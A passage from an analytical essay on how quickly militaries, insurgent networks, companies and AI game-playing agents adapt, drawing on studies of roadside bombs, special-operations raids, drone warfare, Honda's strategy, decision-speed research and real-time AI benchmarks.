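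Shell compares a $265 bomb with the $525,000 armoured vehicle it could disable. In Iraq, armour and jammers raised the number of attacks needed to cause one casualty from five to 20. Even if insurgents needed 20 bombs to disable one vehicle, the bombs would cost $5,300, about 1% of the vehicle's price. In Afghanistan, the number of attacks per casualty fell from 14 to 11 by 2010, so the bombs were becoming more effective.

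Trebbi and colleagues studied declassified records of 94,679 events in Afghanistan from 2006 to 2014. The records cover explosions, bombs that troops cleared, and stores of bombs or materials that troops found. About 39% of the events were explosions. That share did not fall over the period, and an explosion was about as damaging to coalition troops at the end as at the beginning.

Either the new equipment worked and the Taliban kept finding ways to counter it, or much of it never worked. The researchers favour the first explanation, but they could only infer it, because the records of countermeasures are still secret. Their best evidence is that bombs became more effective over the same years against Afghan police and army units that had no coalition support and got few upgrades. If the same would have happened to coalition troops without the new equipment, then all that spending, about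 $4 billion a year on research and development alone, only kept bombs from becoming more effective against them.

### How loose networks learn

A bomber sees at once whether a new method has worked, but the Pentagon's anti-bomb organisation often couldn't tell whether its own methods had. Congressional investigators found it "impossible to demonstrate" which of its programmes were effective, according to *House Questions Joint IED Success Claims* (2008). Four years later, Congress had appropriated more than $18 billion for the organisation, and the US Government Accountability Office's *Warfighter Support* (2012) still called for "strategic outcome-related goals" in its title. The organisation could therefore act quickly and still have a slow decision cycle.

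A network of small cells can improve even if no individual cell learns anything. Suppose 10 cells out of 100 use a method the army can't counter, and the army eliminates half of the others every month. After three months, about 11 of the other 90 are left, so the share using the good method has risen from 10% to nearly half. The supply officer's Hedge rule worked the same way, by halving a road's weight after each ambush.

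Copying makes this much faster. Trebbi and colleagues give several examples from research on other insurgencies. The Irish Republican Army passed bomb designs to groups in Colombia, Spain and Palestine, and insurgents in southern Thailand copied devices from Iraq. Groups can also copy without contact, as Al-Qaeda did when it modelled its 2000 attack on the American destroyer USS Cole on a well-publicised operation by Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, quotes an official who says that hierarchical groups can pass a technique down the chain of command, while smaller groups borrow it and adapt it for use at street level.

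Learning by elimination depletes a network, however. The one in the example shrank from 100 cells to about 21, so it needs a supply of recruits. It also loses the expertise of the cells that disappear. In Afghanistan, nearly all full-time fighters left for Pakistan each winter, and bombs became less effective while they were away. Trebbi and colleagues think this is because the most capable bomb-makers had left. If so, relatively few people had the skill, and losing one of them would have mattered far more than losing an ordinary fighter.

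Secrecy also makes coordination difficult. Cells that avoid contact with each other can copy a bomb, but they will struggle to time a joint offensive or make every member respect a ceasefire. Local trial and error suits roadside bombs because one cell can change its trigger without consulting the others. It is much less suited to changing strategy, which requires cells to act together. Delegated command works better for cutting telephone lines than for crossing a river for the same reason.

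### The progress curve

In manufacturing, the time a factory needs to build an aeroplane tends to fall as it builds more of them. The physicist Neil Johnson and his co-authors tested whether insurgent attacks follow the same kind of learning curve in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (Johnson, Carran and colleagues, 2011). Their formula is

interval before the nth attack = first interval × n^(−b)

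where b measures how fast attacks become more frequent. If the first interval is 100 days, the formula gives:

| b | 10th interval | 100th interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | 1 day |
| 0.5 | 32 days | 10 days |
| 0 | 100 days | 100 days |
| −0.5 | 316 days | 1,000 days |

The data came from iCasualties, a public website that recorded military deaths. For each province of Afghanistan and Iraq, the researchers listed the days on which hostile action killed at least one coalition soldier, up to the summer of 2010. Only about half the provinces had enough of these days to fit a curve. The values of b for those provinces were widely scattered around 0.5.

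Provinces with a long first interval also had a high b, so places that started quietly escalated fastest. For all hostile deaths in Afghan provinces, a straight line fitted this relationship well, with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit):

b = 0.91 × log₁₀(first interval in days) − 1.25

The line lets an analyst forecast a province's later attacks from its first interval alone. If the first interval is 100 days, b is 0.57 and the forecast for the tenth interval is about 27 days. Johnson and colleagues found that their forecasts agreed surprisingly well with the actual attacks in Kandahar, Kabul and Farah over periods of up to several years, and say that even their worst forecast had the right order of magnitude. Johnson told a radio station that the result was only an estimate, but better than nothing (WYSO's *Math Can Predict Insurgent Attacks, Physicist Says*, 2011).

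The researchers explain the curve with a model of a race in which a coin toss after each fatal day moves the insurgents' lead up or down by one step. After n tosses, the typical lead is proportional to √n. If the frequency of attacks is proportional to the lead, the intervals shrink as 1/√n, which gives b = 0.5. The value of b would rise to about 1 if the army never adapted and stay near 0 if it matched every advance. In Iraq, b turned negative around the time of the American troop surge of 2007, meaning that the intervals grew longer.

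But a fair coin favours neither side, and the model still produces a b of 0.5 without any learning if one looks only at the provinces where the insurgents happened to get ahead. Those are the provinces with enough deaths to analyse, so the curve can't distinguish fast adaptation from luck.

The relationship between provinces is also less striking than its R² suggests. According to the formula, every province reaches an interval of about 24 days by around its 13th fatal day, whatever its first interval was. If intervals in most provinces settled at similar lengths, the provinces with the longest first intervals would have to show the steepest falls, even if insurgents there learned nothing from one another. Errors in fitting the curves also strengthen the relationship, because a fit that puts the first interval too high makes the decline too steep.

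*The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, criticizes the version of the study published in *Science* on other grounds. It notes that the 440 fatal bomb attacks in the Afghan data were about 2% of at least 21,000 bombs that exploded or that troops found. For Iraq the share was about 1.4%. The study also leaves out civilians, whose support both sides were fighting over, and barely tests rival explanations.

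Johnson and colleagues had reasons for some of these choices. They ignored non-fatal attacks because these happened almost every day, so the interval could hardly shrink. They also considered whether deaths rose because more troops offered more targets, and replied that in Iraq the surge brought more troops and fewer fatal days. That is a fair answer about troop numbers, but it doesn't rule out growth in the number of insurgents. Attacks may plausibly have become more frequent as insurgents gained experience, but this evidence for it is weak. A later application, *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014), used the same formula on American drone strikes in Pakistan and accepted any fit with a correlation above 20%, a very low threshold.

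### From 18 raids a month to ten a night

The American units that sped up most were the special operations forces hunting al-Qaeda in Iraq under General Stanley McChrystal. In remarks quoted on the blog Isegoria, McChrystal says his task force carried out 18 raids across Iraq in August 2004 and thought this was "breakneck speed". Two years later it was carrying out 300 a month. Modern War Institute's *Rapid and Radical Adaptation in Counterinsurgency* gives a lower starting figure of ten operations in April 2004, but counts only those against the network of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, al-Qaeda's leader in Iraq.

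The delays had come from handling captured material, never from the raids themselves. According to Wheeler, who draws on McChrystal's memoir, the task force used to bring back piles of documents, phones and flash drives, tag many of them with Post-it notes and leave them in a closet. By the time anyone read the material, the people it named would probably have moved.

The reform aimed to connect each raid to the next. The task force worked in a cycle of finding a target, fixing his location, capturing or killing him, examining what the raid turned up and analysing it to choose the next target. In *Dismantling al-Qaida in Iraq*, Collins lists the changes that supported this cycle. McChrystal flattened the hierarchy, sent out more liaison officers and formed two task forces that brought in other government agencies. He also expanded interrogation, surveillance and the analysis of captured material.

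Within about two years the task force could complete the cycle three times in a night. McChrystal says the second and third targets were people his staff hadn't known existed when the night began. Finding them didn't require forecasting who they would be, but someone had to foresee the need for interrogators, analysts and surveillance aircraft and put them in place beforehand.

The monthly total rose almost seventeen-fold, but the cycle may not have shortened by as much, because more teams working at the same time would also raise the total. More teams make an insurgent more likely to be raided at some point, while a shorter cycle gives him less time to flee after someone who knows him is captured.

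Violence in Iraq fell sharply between 2007 and 2008, and people still dispute how much the raids contributed. The study *Secret Weapon* credits the interagency teams with a major part in the decline, arguing that they put the insurgents on the defensive and gave measures to protect the population a chance to work. It acknowledges that most accounts instead credit new American leadership, the surge or payments to Sunni tribal leaders.

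The timing suggests that fast raids alone were not enough. The task force was carrying out 300 raids a month by August 2006, but according to Shell, bomb attacks began to fall steeply only in June 2007. By then the surge had been under way for six months, and Sunni tribesmen were starting to work with American forces in what became known as the Awakening. Shell reports that raids on bomb-making networks killed or captured 691 "high-value terrorists" over 18 months of the surge and Awakening, and thinks the effects of the three are difficult to separate. The raids may well have made it safer for tribesmen to change sides, in which case it is a mistake to assign each factor a separate share of the decline.

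### Why faster raids did not settle Afghanistan

Coalition and Afghan special operations forces carried out about 7,100 missions in Afghanistan between 30 May and 2 December 2010, according to coalition figures given to The Long War Journal (2010). That is about 38 a day, nearly four times the rate of McChrystal's task force in August 2006, though the 2010 figure covers more units. The forces reported killing or capturing more than 600 insurgent leaders and about 6,100 other fighters.

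The insurgency survived this. Shell finds that attacks remained high after 2012 and varied more with the seasons than from year to year. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021.

The sanctuary in Pakistan was probably a large part of the reason. Fast raids work best against people who have no time to recover, but each winter the Taliban's full-time fighters went to Pakistan, where most of these raids couldn't reach them. They had months there to replace leaders and think about what had gone wrong. The raids removed about 1,100 people a month in 2010. An insurgency that recruited that many would keep its numbers up, as the Red Army did on a far larger scale in 1941, but it would still lose experience, so it matters that the bomb-makers survived.

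To succeed, the coalition needed an Afghan government that could hold the country without foreign troops. Building one takes years, no matter how quickly soldiers carry out raids. The Taliban only needed to still be fighting when the foreign troops left. Their strategy depended on one long-range forecast, that those troops would eventually leave, and it could succeed even if they misjudged many individual battles.

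As early as 2005, General John Abizaid, who then commanded American forces in the region, warned that the war in Iraq "could unravel on us by wearing down the American public", as Atkinson reports. Roadside bombs were well suited to this because they caused steady casualties at little risk to the bombers. The coalition eventually reduced its own losses in Afghanistan by handing the fighting to Afghan forces, but bomb attacks on those forces rose by 124% in 2012, when they took the lead.

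Patience would have done little for the Taliban if they had stopped adapting. Had the coalition's jammers, detectors and vehicles made roadside bombs useless, foreign governments could have kept troops there with far fewer deaths. The insurgents' quick local changes kept casualties high, and sanctuary and modest political needs let them wait until their opponents would no longer accept the losses. In Iraq, by contrast, many Sunni tribesmen turned against al-Qaeda, so the insurgents lost some of the people who had sheltered them. That changed the war more than another increase in raids could have. But it didn't end the insurgency for good, and Shell notes that by 2017 the Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, was making improvised weapons on a nearly industrial scale.

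### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

Since 2022 Russia and Ukraine have fought a similar contest between drones and jammers, this time between two states. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist quoted by the think tank CEPA, estimated that both were developing new drones and defences in cycles of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko says a cycle typically takes a few months and sometimes a few weeks. Molloy, who interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, also describes cycles of weeks in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*. According to *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026), Ukraine has cut some development times from years to weeks or even days.

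These are estimates by analysts and participants, and they don't all describe the same cycle. A workshop may change a drone's software in a day, but supplying a whole army with a new model takes much longer. To measure the cycle properly, someone would have to sample changes and record when one side first used each change and when the other side first had an effective countermeasure.

Which side benefits again depends on how quickly each responds. If one side always takes two weeks to respond and the other takes thirteen, the faster side has the working countermeasure 87% of the time. If both sides speed up, the main effects are higher costs and less time to train people on the current equipment.

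Molloy reports that most small attack drones used two main radio frequency bands in 2023. By 2025 they had spread over a far wider range, and neither side's jammers could cover all of it along the whole front. Both sides had also begun to control some drones through a thin fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect. A defender who could predict the next frequency perfectly or retune a jammer in an hour would have gained nothing against these cable-controlled drones.

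Unlike a bomb-making cell, a state must also produce its new designs in enormous numbers. Molloy reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and that more than 500 companies made 4.5 million in 2025. Just Security reports that Ukraine, whose military spending is less than half of Russia's, responded by speeding up production. By early 2026 Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day. CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* attributes Ukraine's progress that spring to large numbers of precise strikes. Ukraine's success could owe as much to volume as to quick adaptation.

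Mass production also makes it harder to keep trying new things. Ukrainian manufacturers have begun to standardise their designs, because an army struggles to supply, repair and train people on what Molloy calls a "zoo of drones". They are trying to keep some flexibility with modular designs that let a workshop replace the radio without redesigning the aircraft.

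## Planned and emergent strategy in companies

Company managers have to choose how much of their whole strategy to fix in advance and how much to leave open, much as Ukraine's drone makers do with a design. Researchers can compare hundreds of companies, so they don't have to argue from one military campaign, though the comparisons have problems too.

A strategy is deliberate if a company does what its leaders intended, and emergent if a pattern forms in its actions that nobody intended. A bakery that plans five branches and opens them has a deliberate strategy. If its staff keep baking more of whatever sold last week, and after three years it mostly sells pizza, its focus on pizza is an emergent strategy. Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, place real strategies on a continuum between the two.

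One mixed type they describe is the "umbrella" strategy, in which leaders set limits and others choose freely within them. Mission command works similarly. *Intended and Realized Strategies*, a textbook chapter from Oregon State University, describes a similar arrangement in large companies, where headquarters sets performance targets and budgets, and division managers adjust and experiment.

An emergent strategy can develop slowly, since a company can drift into a new business over decades. But it shows what a company can achieve without forecasting where it will end up.

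### Honda's motorcycles in America

Both sides cite Honda's success in selling motorcycles to Americans. In 1975 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) reported to the British government on why the country's motorcycle industry was collapsing. *Learning from Japan* (Mair, 1999) summarises the report's findings. Between 1968 and 1974 the North American market for medium and large motorcycles more than doubled, while the British share fell from 11% to 1%. By 1974 Honda alone had 43%.

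BCG attributed Honda's success to low costs. Honda had built huge numbers of small motorcycles in Japan, which lowered its costs, and lower prices then brought it more customers and still more volume. BCG relied on the "experience curve", the idea that unit costs fall by a fixed share each time a company's total output doubles. If the share is 20%, a company that has built eight times as many motorcycles as its rival makes each one for about half the cost. However, BCG had no figures for Honda's costs and inferred them from Honda's falling prices.

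In 1984 the management scholar Richard Pascale published a different account, based on interviews with the Honda managers who had opened the American business in 1959. Kihachiro Kawashima, who led the business, said they had no definite strategy. They divided their first stock equally among four models and expected the larger ones to sell best, but those broke down. Meanwhile, shops outside the motorcycle trade were asking to sell the smallest model, the Super Cub, and its sales took off. Honda didn't run its advertisement "You meet the nicest people on a Honda" until 1963, when sales were already climbing.

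These accounts of Honda's strategy conflict less than their supporters suggest, because they mostly cover different years. BCG wrote only two short passages about Honda's arrival in America. Honda could easily have improvised in 1959 and pursued low costs ten years later.

Mair thinks Pascale exaggerates how much Honda had to learn. Honda was already mass-producing the Super Cub for Japan, where it had sold an earlier model through bicycle shops since 1952. Takeo Fujisawa, who ran the business side of Honda, had chosen America even though his managers preferred Europe and Asia. Mair also cites a history of the company according to which Fujisawa planned from the start to rely heavily on the Super Cub there. But only one in four motorcycles in the first shipment was a Super Cub, which is hard to reconcile with that account.

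*Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda* (Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron, 2016) draws on recorded interviews with Kawashima and a conversation with the last surviving member of his original team. It argues that Kawashima made important decisions by following what Fujisawa, his former mentor, had done in Japan. Fujisawa didn't know about these choices, so he couldn't have intended them, but Kawashima wasn't simply reacting to the market either. Sherman inferred Grant's wishes in a similar way in 1864. Following precedent saves a great deal of time when headquarters is overseas, provided the new situation resembles the old one.

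In 1966 Honda's American sales fell from about 20,000 motorcycles a month to 8,000, and at worst to 2,000. It had 300,000 unsold machines. Fujisawa blamed Honda's complacency in not updating the Super Cub. Honda recovered by selling larger motorcycles, as it had originally forecast, but several years later than it expected.

Kay (2004), in *Driving through the spin on Honda's big success*, says there is no true story of Honda and no point in debating one. In his view, a company with a distinctive skill, an innovative product and the right shops can succeed, whether by planning or by luck. That may be enough for a manager who wants to copy Honda, but it leaves open how much foresight Honda's success required.

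### Mintzberg against the planners

Henry Mintzberg used Pascale's account in a 1991 exchange with Igor Ansoff, a leading advocate of formal planning. According to Mair, Mintzberg argued that a rational planner would never have tried to sell small motorcycles to Americans. He accepted that planning had its place, but said a company first had to discover a strategy that worked, so he scored the debate 1–0 to learning. In *Rethinking Strategic Planning Part II*, Mintzberg adds that no technique can create a strategy. He would rename strategic planning "strategic programming", because it works out the consequences of an existing strategy.

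Honda alone is weak evidence for a general claim about strategy. Mair found that writers had used the company to support seven different theories of strategy, and that all of them left out its crises. Honda also didn't learn reliably, since its American dealers repeatedly asked for minivans and sports-utility vehicles from the mid-1980s and it resisted for about ten years.

Michael Goold, who had worked on the BCG report, raised a more practical objection. The British manufacturers were nearly bankrupt, so telling them to try various models and see what sold would have been useless. Honda could afford to get its first American stock wrong because it was selling so many motorcycles in Japan. Goold conceded that BCG hadn't found a workable answer for the British either.

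### Eight computer firms

Eisenhardt (1989) studied decision speed directly in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*. In 1984 and 1985, she and her colleagues interviewed every member of the top management team at eight American microcomputer firms. They reconstructed ten major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product, and timed each from the first deliberate step to the commitment to act.

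| | Four fast firms | Four slow firms |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 1.5 to 4 months | 6 to 18 months |
| Alternatives considered | Two to four, all at once | Two, at three of the firms one after the other |
| Regular operations meetings per week | Two or three | None to two |
| Experienced adviser to the chief executive | At all four | At none |
| Sales over the following year | Up by at least 50% at all four | One firm bankrupt, one down 30%, one down 1%, one up 50% under a new chief executive |

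Eisenhardt gives the averages as 2.8 and 14 months. The durations in her table average 2.4 and 12 months, but the ratio is five to one either way.

Eisenhardt found that fast deciders used more information and considered more options than slow ones, contrary to what other researchers had expected. The fast teams followed orders, cash and stock levels daily or weekly, so they already knew the state of the business when a big decision came up. One of the slow firms, which she calls Omicron, spent about six months forecasting technical trends. She concludes that current information, rather than attempts to predict the future, speeds up decisions.

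Her own cases suggest a less extreme conclusion. Two of the fast firms did forecast, but over short periods and with simple tools. The firm she calls Zap started looking for a partner because its computer model predicted a cash shortage. The other planned for the worst outcome of each major decision.

Considering several options at once also protected the fast firms from bad forecasts. Zap negotiated with several possible partners while it arranged bank credit and prepared to sell shares to the public. When its preferred partner withdrew, it quickly signed with its second choice. Presidential, a slow firm, spent nine months on a single product idea, and when that failed, it needed five more months to find another. Preparing several options in parallel helped the fast agent in the tracking model in the same way.

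Giving one person all the power didn't reliably speed up decisions. Alpha's chief executive worked alone on a product decision and took a year. The fast teams discussed each decision, and their chief executive chose if they couldn't agree.

Eisenhardt calls the link between decision speed and performance "tenuous", and warns that an impulsive chief executive might make fatal errors. She studied only eight firms, in an industry she chose because it was changing so quickly. The interviewers probably also had some idea of which firms were thriving when they judged which were fast. Her figures leave out lead time because she measured only up to the commitment to act. An AI chief executive that decided in seconds would shorten the decision time but not the lead time.

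### Larger samples and missing failures

In *Strategic decision speed and firm performance*, Baum and Wally (2003) used a much larger sample. They collected data from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000 and found that faster strategic decisions predicted higher growth and profits later. Because they measured performance after speed, the later performance can't have caused the earlier speed. But a firm already doing well in 1996 may have had the money and confidence to decide quickly, and may have kept doing well regardless of its speed.

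The boss's ability could also explain both fast decisions and good performance. *Personal and Structural Determinants of the Pace of Strategic Decision-Making* (Wally and Baum, 1994), an earlier study of 151 firms, found that chief executives with greater cognitive ability and more tolerance for risk decided faster. Such people may run better companies for reasons unrelated to speed. The executives were also describing their own firms, and someone whose company has just had a good year may well remember its decisions as fast.

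Failed firms are harder to survey than surviving ones. Suppose 100 fast firms and 100 slow ones start out the same size. Over four years, 30 of the fast firms go bankrupt and the rest grow by 50%, while five of the slow firms go bankrupt and the rest grow by 25%. A survey of survivors would show that fast firms grew twice as much. But if the bankrupt firms count as total losses, the fast group as a whole grew by 5% and the slow group by about 19%. A four-year study will miss some of the firms' worst decisions unless it also tracks the firms that disappear.

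Shepherd (2020) notes that the few studies of decision speed conflict, and that nobody has settled whether speed helps or harms the quality of decisions. Share prices may not be a reliable way to settle the question, because the analysts who advise investors have views about speed itself. Research described by the Mendoza School of Business found that analysts want a new chief executive to act fast if the company is healthy and the appointee is an insider, but distrust both haste and delay if the company is in trouble.

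### Does planning pay?

There is more evidence on planning. *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019) combined 87 correlations from 31 studies of companies and public bodies and found an average correlation of 0.23 between planning and performance. If both followed a bell curve, about 57% of the organisations that planned more than the median would perform better than the median, compared with 43% of those that planned less.

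Formal planning, in which an organisation analyses itself and its surroundings, sets goals and writes plans, mattered most. Comprehensive planning, in which managers weigh many options, mattered almost as much. Involving a wide range of people mattered significantly less. Planning was most strongly linked to effectiveness, which means achieving the organisation's own goals, and least strongly to efficiency.

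For companies, the result is weaker than the average suggests. Studies that measured planning and performance in the same survey found a stronger link between them than studies that used separate sources. For formal planning in American companies, the researchers' regression implies a correlation of about 0.4 if success means reaching goals and both measures come from one survey. It implies only about 0.1 if success is financial and the measures come from separate sources, which would reduce the 57% to 54%. The difference between the two definitions of success could be due to chance, but the difference between one survey and separate sources probably isn't. The researchers' two tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, gave conflicting results.

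*Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* (Hamann, Halw and Guenther, 2022), a larger analysis covering 183 samples, also found a positive link between planning and performance. TU Dresden's summary of that work, *Does corporate planning pay off* (2023), reports that the link has been stable over time and is stronger for manufacturers than for other firms. Lead time may explain the difference, since a factory takes longer to build or convert than a consultancy takes to change its services. As with speed, successful firms may plan more because they can afford the planning staff.

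George and colleagues conclude that the critics of planning lack evidence. Their results count against the claim that planning makes organisations too rigid to perform well, but don't refute Mintzberg's point about where strategies come from. A company could find a good strategy by chance and then benefit from planning how to carry it out. George and colleagues found that planning helped most with reaching goals that someone had already chosen, as Mintzberg would expect.

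Speed and planning seem compatible in these studies. Eisenhardt's fast teams weighed several options and tied their decisions to budgets and engineering schedules, although one team kept its whole strategy to three pages.

### Rivals who stay in business

Most companies compete by trying to please customers and rarely set out to destroy a rival. A firm that launches a product six months early gains sales even if competitors understand exactly what it is doing. Business is therefore more like following a moving target than fighting a dogfight, so studies of ordinary firms are weak evidence about opponents who try to break each other's ability to respond.

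In the early 1980s, Honda fought Yamaha for the Japanese motorcycle market. Yamaha had built a large new factory because it believed Honda was too busy with cars to defend its lead. Mair recounts how Honda struck back just as Yamaha had to pay for the factory but wasn't yet earning from it. Yamaha publicly admitted failure after its share fell from 37% to 23% within eighteen months, while Honda's rose from 38% to 43%.

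BCG consultants later cited this as a victory for speed, because Honda had brought out new models faster than Yamaha could. In their earlier account, Honda had also cut prices sharply, filled its dealers' showrooms with stock and drawn on its profits from cars. A smaller company with equally quick designers might not have survived the price war. Honda gained only five of the 14 percentage points that Yamaha lost, and other manufacturers gained the remaining nine.

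## AI agents tested under a running clock

Historical cases rarely separate speed from other advantages. Yamaha lost to a rival that was both quicker and richer, and the army that defeated France in 1940 had a better plan as well as greater speed. Researchers can isolate the effect of speed in AI agents by having the same agent play the same game under two conditions. In one, the game pauses while the agent thinks, so only the quality of its decisions affects its score. In the other, which researchers call a live clock, the game keeps moving. The difference between the two scores shows how much the agent loses by being slow.

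### The same games, paused and running

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this kind called RealtimeBench. It has 180 tasks in six types of game: Mario, Snake, Tetris, Temple (running and dodging obstacles), River (steering and shooting along a river) and Bird (flapping through gaps between pipes). The scores below come from 60 of these tasks, because the researchers reserved the other 120 for improving agents and choosing between versions of them.

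The agent reads a written description of the current position and picks one of the permitted actions. Until its answer arrives, the game keeps using the agent's previous command. A score of 100 means the agent reached a fixed target, such as eating 85 pieces of food in Snake.

The main comparison is between GPT-6.1-sol and Jev. GPT-6.1-sol is a language model that reasons before it answers and takes about 19 seconds per response. Jev is a "decision model" that only scores the options it is given and takes about half a second.

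| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 |
| Temple | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 |
| River | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 |
| Bird | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.51 | 28.3 | 13.51 |

GPT-6.1-sol wins five of the six paused games and loses all six live ones. In the snake game, the snake moves 1.5 times a second and GPT-6.1-sol typically needs 14 seconds to answer, so the snake makes about 21 moves on an old command. Much shorter delays can also kill the snake. In one recorded game, a left turn was safe when the agent observed the board, but the agent took 824 milliseconds to answer and the snake moves every 667 milliseconds. The snake had already moved down a square, so the turn took it into a deadly decoy.

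Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*, give a simple formula for comparisons like this:

slow agent's lead = difference in skill − difference in losses from delay

GPT-6.1-sol scores 15.5 points higher than Jev when the games wait for the agents to act. When the games run in real time, its score drops 27.5 points more than Jev's, which puts it 12 points behind.

The result depends on the pace of the games. When Pan and colleagues doubled the speed, Jev's average fell to 6.6, while GPT-6.1-sol's was already so low that it could hardly fall further. They didn't test slower games, but GPT-6.1-sol would have to overtake Jev at some slower pace, since it does better than Jev when the game is paused, and a paused game is the extreme case of a slow one.

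Bird is the only game in which Jev did no worse playing live. In Bird, the agent picks a schedule of flaps, which continues while it works on its next answer. Pan and colleagues suggest this is why Jev's play held up, though they haven't tested the explanation. If they are right, a short plan can make up for a short delay. The schedule was not enough for GPT-6.1-sol, which typically took 5.5 seconds to answer in Bird.

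Speed alone wasn't enough either. Before the researchers added extra instructions, the best of the 13 models was StartLux 27B, which averaged 16.62 and took 0.82 seconds to answer. The fastest, JevK5 4B, answered in a quarter of a second and scored 7.42. A smaller version of StartLux answered three times as fast as the 27B model but scored 12.22, and the smaller of two Clef models also did worse than the larger, slower one. Once answers take less than a second, better decisions seem to matter more in these games than faster ones.

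The 19 seconds for GPT-6.1-sol include network delays, and the researchers ran it only at a medium level of reasoning, so it might have scored higher live with less reasoning. But two language models marketed as fast also did poorly, scoring 5.95 and 2.44. The better of them, MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, usually answered in under a second in Mario, but one answer in twenty took more than 13 seconds. At that rate, it has a 36% chance of giving 20 answers in a row without such a delay.

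### A war game under fog

RealtimeBench has enemies and obstacles but no opponent that plans. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes such an opponent in a war game called STAR. Two language models command identical armies on a hexagonal grid with hills, forests and cities, and each sees only part of the map. In the turn-based mode, they can think without a time limit. In the real-time mode, thinking takes time they could use to give orders. The researchers ranked the models with a version of the Elo system that gives extra credit for winning quickly and with few losses.

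The turn-based ranking has 14 models and the real-time ranking has 18. Nine models appear in both:

| Model | Turn-based place and win rate | Real-time place and win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1st, 100% | 17th, 21% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3rd, 81% | 4th, 62% |
| GLM-4.6 | 4th, 71% | 1st, 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6th, 54% | 18th, 17% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 7th, 50% | 13th, 42% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9th, 39% | 7th, 57% |
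| Qwen3-8B | 10th, 30% | 12th, 45% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 11th, 23% | 2nd, 73% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13th, 14% | 15th, 34% |

Among these nine models, rankings in the two modes are almost uncorrelated (the rank correlation is about −0.07). The line-ups differ, so this comparison is rougher than the one in RealtimeBench, and win rates can't be compared between columns.

The two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B allow a fairer comparison. The Thinking version reasons at length, while the Instruct version answers directly. Thinking was rated 128 points higher than Instruct when the game paused for their responses, but 184 points lower when the game kept running.

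Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct was the most active model, with 492 actions per game, but GLM-4.6 was rated slightly higher with only 178. The difference in rating was within the margin of error. About 30% of each model's commands failed. Qwen3-32B took only 43 actions per game and came last. Li and colleagues attribute part of GLM-4.6's success to the well-optimised servers it ran on, so a model's speed depends on who runs it and how much they spend.

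### Speeding up one model

Engineers can make a model answer faster by compressing it, which means storing its numbers less precisely, but this also makes its answers worse. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used compression to vary speed in small steps across two settings. In the fighting game Street Fighter, a small model played 40 matches against an uncompressed copy of itself that took 349 milliseconds to answer. A larger model traded Nvidia and Amazon shares on a simulated exchange that used prices from a single day in August 2024.

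The mildest compression in the table keeps all layers at 8 bits, which usually does very little damage. Each later row has more layers at 4 bits.

| Share of layers at 4 bits | Street Fighter: response time, matches won | Trading: response time, gain for the day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 222 ms, 72.5% | 801 ms, 23.1% |
| 20% | 207 ms, 77.5% | 713 ms, 26.5% |
| 40% | 192 ms, 62.5% | 623 ms, 12.9% |
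| 60% | 178 ms, 12.5% | 558 ms, 0% |

The first Street Fighter result is close to a pure test of speed, because the two players were nearly identical except that one was about 1.6 times as fast. The faster player won 29 of 40 matches. The best result, 80%, came with 30% of the layers at 4 bits, but that is only three more wins and could easily be luck, unlike the collapse further down the table. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so responding in less than 200 milliseconds gives no advantage.

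A model half the size of the one in the table lost 3.3% of its money when it answered in 619 milliseconds, and 12.9% when it was sped up to 394 milliseconds. These figures are weak evidence about real markets, because they cover only two shares on one day and the designers' pricing rule directly rewarded quick answers. But they show that a fast agent with poor judgement may just make its mistakes sooner, as critics of the simple reading of Boyd would expect.

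### Thinking before the game

Boyd's practised pilot breaks into a turn without comparing options because he compared them in training. Pan and colleagues tried to give Jev the same advantage by using GPT-6.1-sol to teach it.

First, Jev plays some games live and fails. GPT-6.1-sol then studies the recordings and tries alternatives from saved positions, with the game paused or slowed down. It writes short instructions, Jev tests them at full speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revises them. Finally, the researchers compare the new instructions with the old ones on separate tasks and keep whichever score higher. One lesson for Snake was to check the next turn as well as the immediate move, and to keep an escape route open. Jev plays the scored games without help from GPT-6.1-sol.

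After two rounds, Jev's average live score had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. The process cost about $24 in fees. Jev's live score was still below the 28.3 it had scored without lessons when the games paused for it, and far below its teacher's paused score of 43.9.

Thinking about the failures wasn't enough to produce these gains. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote instructions from the recordings without any experiments, Jev scored 13.08, slightly worse than before. Experiments by only the teacher or only the student made little difference. When both ran experiments, one round raised the score to 19.35, although that version also had more practice in total.

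The same instructions helped other models too, but unevenly. StartLux 4B doubled its average to 25.05, and about four fifths of that gain came from Temple. StartLux 27B improved in four games and got worse in two.

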